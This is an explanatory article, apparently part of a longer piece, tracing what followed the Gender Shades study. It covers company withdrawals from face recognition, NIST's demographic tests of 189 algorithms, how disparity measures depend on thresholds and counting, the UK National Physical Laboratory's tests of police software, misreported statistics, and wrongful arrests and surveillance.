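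In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her May 2019 testimony to Congress, Buolamwini (2019) objected that no US restrictions stopped private companies from gathering face data without consent. Her own benchmark used portraits of public figures because of this concern about consent. But the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announced that the group would stop providing the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. The group planned to release the systems' original outputs instead.

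### From better accuracy to withdrawal

Buolamwini didn't think accuracy was enough. She told Congress that the improved systems still did worst on women of colour, and that a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when companies analyse millions of faces. Microsoft's improved system would still mislabel about 150,000 out of ten million darker-skinned women. She also argued that accurate software could be used for mass surveillance. In late 2018 she and Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology had launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to rule out lethal uses and to address bias. Very few vendors signed, and several well-known ones declined.

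At that stage the large companies favoured regulating face recognition over withdrawing it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in January 2019 that a sweeping ban on all government use "clearly goes too far". The companies changed position in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its API. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and in May 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades in letters to Amazon since before the protests, so the study was part of the pressure, but the timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

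Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with software that guessed age and emotional state. It said it had chosen not to offer a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" such things from a face. Inaccuracy probably wasn't why it dropped the gender labels, since the company had cut its error rate on darker-skinned women to about 1.5% five years earlier. By the study's fifth anniversary, IBM no longer made face recognition or facial analysis software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League.

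Amazon stayed in the business. In July 2026 AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still covered facial analysis, face comparison and face search.

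## Later tests of face recognition and later news coverage

Buolamwini and Gebru did not test face recognition itself. In December 2019, Grother and colleagues at NIST published tests of 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. They found large differences between demographic groups, but the pattern only partly fits the Times headline.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

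The team used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots included a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Craig Watson, a NIST manager, explained in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that NIST ran the software on its own computers and did not share the photographs. Companies therefore couldn't rebuild the test set the way IBM had rebuilt the set of parliamentary portraits.

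Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits Gender Shades with prompting NIST's work on demographics. That is partly right. Grother and colleagues wrote that they wanted to quantify "analogous effects" in face recognition, but NIST had been publishing smaller demographic comparisons of one-to-one matching since 2017.

The researchers counted false positives in one-to-one matching by comparing photographs of different people and recording how often the similarity score reached the threshold. They used the same threshold for everyone, because most real systems do. Many academic studies had instead fixed the false positive rate and compared only the missed matches, which hides the differences NIST was looking for.

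False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, and in the US mugshots the rates were highest for American Indians. Women's rates were typically two to five times men's.

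False negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of one person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. An algorithm that gives every pair of Black faces a relatively high score will find more of the true matches but also produce more false ones. "Accurate, if you're a white guy" is therefore a fair rough description of false positives for many algorithms, but a poor one of false negatives.

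False positive rates were higher for African American women in one-to-many searches of mugshots, according to NIST's announcement, carried in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). Grother said this kind of error matters because it "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates" for further scrutiny. Gender Shades had also found its highest error rates among darker-skinned women, but the resemblance doesn't prove a common cause. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes or measure skin tone.

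### Are the best algorithms unbiased?

Within six weeks ITIF published a reply, "The Critics Were Wrong", which called the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited the reply in its own paper on the NIST data.

NIST's text gives this reading some support. Grother and colleagues detected no demographic difference in false positives for some one-to-many algorithms, including those from Idemia and NEC. By many measures, NEC's algorithm was the most accurate they had tested. They also expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller demographic differences because such algorithms make fewer errors.

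NIST said in its announcement that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate, but this doesn't mean that the most accurate algorithms were all equitable. Developers had competed mainly to reduce false negatives, so an algorithm could rank high even if its false positive rates differed between demographic groups. Six years later, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, still described leading algorithms as very accurate but generally uneven in how they distribute errors, though it added that some developers had dealt with the problem.

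At one extreme in NIST's examples, an algorithm produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while at the other, an algorithm kept every group's rate within about three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arose because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which created more chances for a wrong match among East Asian women. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to about 60-fold.

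In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) said that a recent leading algorithm will find the right person if the photographs are good enough and not too far apart in time, but he listed demographics among the caveats. One algorithm in his slides returned a wrong match for 1 in 16 East Asian women, at a threshold set for a wrong-match rate of 1 in 500. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences also persisted in one-to-one matching. ITIF was right that bias isn't inevitable, but a buyer can't conclude from a good overall score that an algorithm is unbiased.

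### How a tiny error rate becomes a large one

Some people responded to the 2019 results with "so what?", since even the worst one-to-one error rates could look tiny. NIST answers with a made-up example in which the software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. In a test with equal numbers of each, the software would be right more than 99.999% of the time, yet its error rate for women would be 100 times its rate for men.

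Suppose police search a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men for somebody who isn't in it. If the software compares the photograph with every face, a search for a woman has about an 18% chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

The size of the disparity also depends on whether one counts comparisons or searches. It is 100-fold per comparison but only about 23-fold per search. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* therefore lists several summary measures, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable.

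### A test of the British police system

British police forces search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an independent test of the Cognitec software the forces use. The researchers recruited 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

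With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The researchers also ran searches for people whose photographs they had left out of the gallery. The table shows how often the software returned a false match for two of the groups, with ratios and gaps calculated from the Laboratory's figures.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
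|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 5 | 56.7 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 | 35.3 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | about 100 | 9.8 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | undefined | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.0 |

A regulator who compared ratios would prefer 0.70 to 0.80, while one who compared gaps would prefer 0.80. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the results were unequal in another way, because the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

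The figure of "about 100" is imprecise, because the white women's rate at 0.80 corresponds to roughly one false match in 800 searches. The gap of ten percentage points is more reliable, since sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. At the same threshold, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a single figure for Black people would have hidden most of the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru made the same argument for looking at race and gender together when they studied gender classification.

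The Home Office has not disclosed which threshold police use, but said that at the operational setting the software found a true match in over 99% of searches. In the Laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches are large. The real rates may differ from the Laboratory's, because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery and many police images come from CCTV or phones.

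Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the complaint had some basis, but the council knowingly returned to a setting with more bias. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed no one had told it about the bias earlier.

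The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, one of the developers NIST had singled out in 2019 for similar false positive rates across demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that the new software made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. This is good evidence that police don't have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment as sharply as they did with the old software. It doesn't prove that the bias is gone, because the test included only about 590 searches for Black women whose photos weren't in the database, and could have missed an actual false match rate of one in 200. At a much stricter threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

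### How politicians and campaigners used the study

In September 2018 Kamala Harris, then a senator, and several colleagues wrote to the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about bias in facial analysis, drawing on research that included Gender Shades. The study was most directly relevant to the two commissions' work, since companies sold software that analysed customers' or job applicants' faces. Its relevance to FBI searches had to be inferred, because the study tested a different task.

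The same inference came up in Congress in May 2019, at a hearing on face recognition. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini which group the algorithms worked best on, and she answered, "White men." Her measurements supported that answer for software that labels gender. NIST's results seven months later supported it for false positives in many face recognition algorithms, but not for false negatives or for every developer.

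San Francisco had banned its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition eight days before the hearing. Somerville and Oakland followed that summer, and Boston in June 2020. San Francisco's ordinance cited both racial injustice and continuous government monitoring as reasons for the ban, so better software would have addressed only the first. Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) covers similar issues, starting with Buolamwini and the white mask and moving on to police cameras in London.

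### What happens to the numbers in retelling

IBM's software had a 34.7% error rate in labelling the gender of darker-skinned women. Shortening this to "facial recognition misidentifies 35% of Black women" changes the task from labelling gender to identifying people, applies one company's result to a whole technology, replaces skin type with race and omits the date. The date matters because IBM's error rate had halved by August 2018. Gizmodo made a milder version of this mistake in 2018 when it attributed the 35% to "the software".

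Scientific American also misdescribed NIST's figures when it introduced its interview by saying that some algorithms were "up to 100 times better at identifying white faces". The hundredfold difference was in false positives. An algorithm can produce those 100 times as often for one group as for another and still recognise members of both almost equally often. In the interview itself, Watson explained the distinction correctly and called the factor of 100 the worst case.

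### From error rates to arrests and surveillance

In June 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the Times that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched a still from a shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. That December she reported that police in New Jersey had jailed Nijeer Parks, also a Black man, after another false match. Grother cited both cases in his 2026 talk as examples of incorrect arrests.

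These stories document the harm that Gender Shades could only suggest, but individual cases can't establish an error rate. They also involve men, although the tests found the highest error rates among Black women. One likely reason is that police search for men far more often, which can lead to more wrongful arrests even at a lower error rate. In the British arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, police arrested more than eight times as many Black men as Black women.

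The Laboratory estimated how the two effects would combine if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, at a threshold of 0.70. Black women would make up about 1% of the searches but 9% of the false top matches, while White men would make up 69% of the searches and 29% of the false top matches. These figures assume the balanced gallery used in the test, and the real database is almost certainly not balanced.

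Investigators often use no threshold, as in Washington County, so a search for anyone who isn't in the database returns a full list of wrong candidates. Because this happens whichever group the person belongs to, Grother and colleagues argued that demographic differences in an algorithm's false positive rate don't matter in such searches, but how people review the list does. Research they cite found that people are often poor at reviewing these lists. The Home Office also relies on human review, by a trained operator and then an investigating officer. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

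Errors matter more in live surveillance because most of the people it scans are bystanders. At a stadium with 50,000 visitors, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 50 innocent people. In London, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its system had produced thousands of false matches.

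By 2026 reporters were also writing about US immigration agents who used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. An error could lead agents to detain a citizen. A correct match may also do harm, because it lets an agent identify a protester or passer-by who has given no reason for suspicion, and people can't easily hide their faces in public. Supporters of face recognition point out that accurate searches also find dangerous offenders and missing people. Even if error rates were equal across groups, whether those benefits justify a particular use would still depend on who may search, for what purpose and with what oversight.
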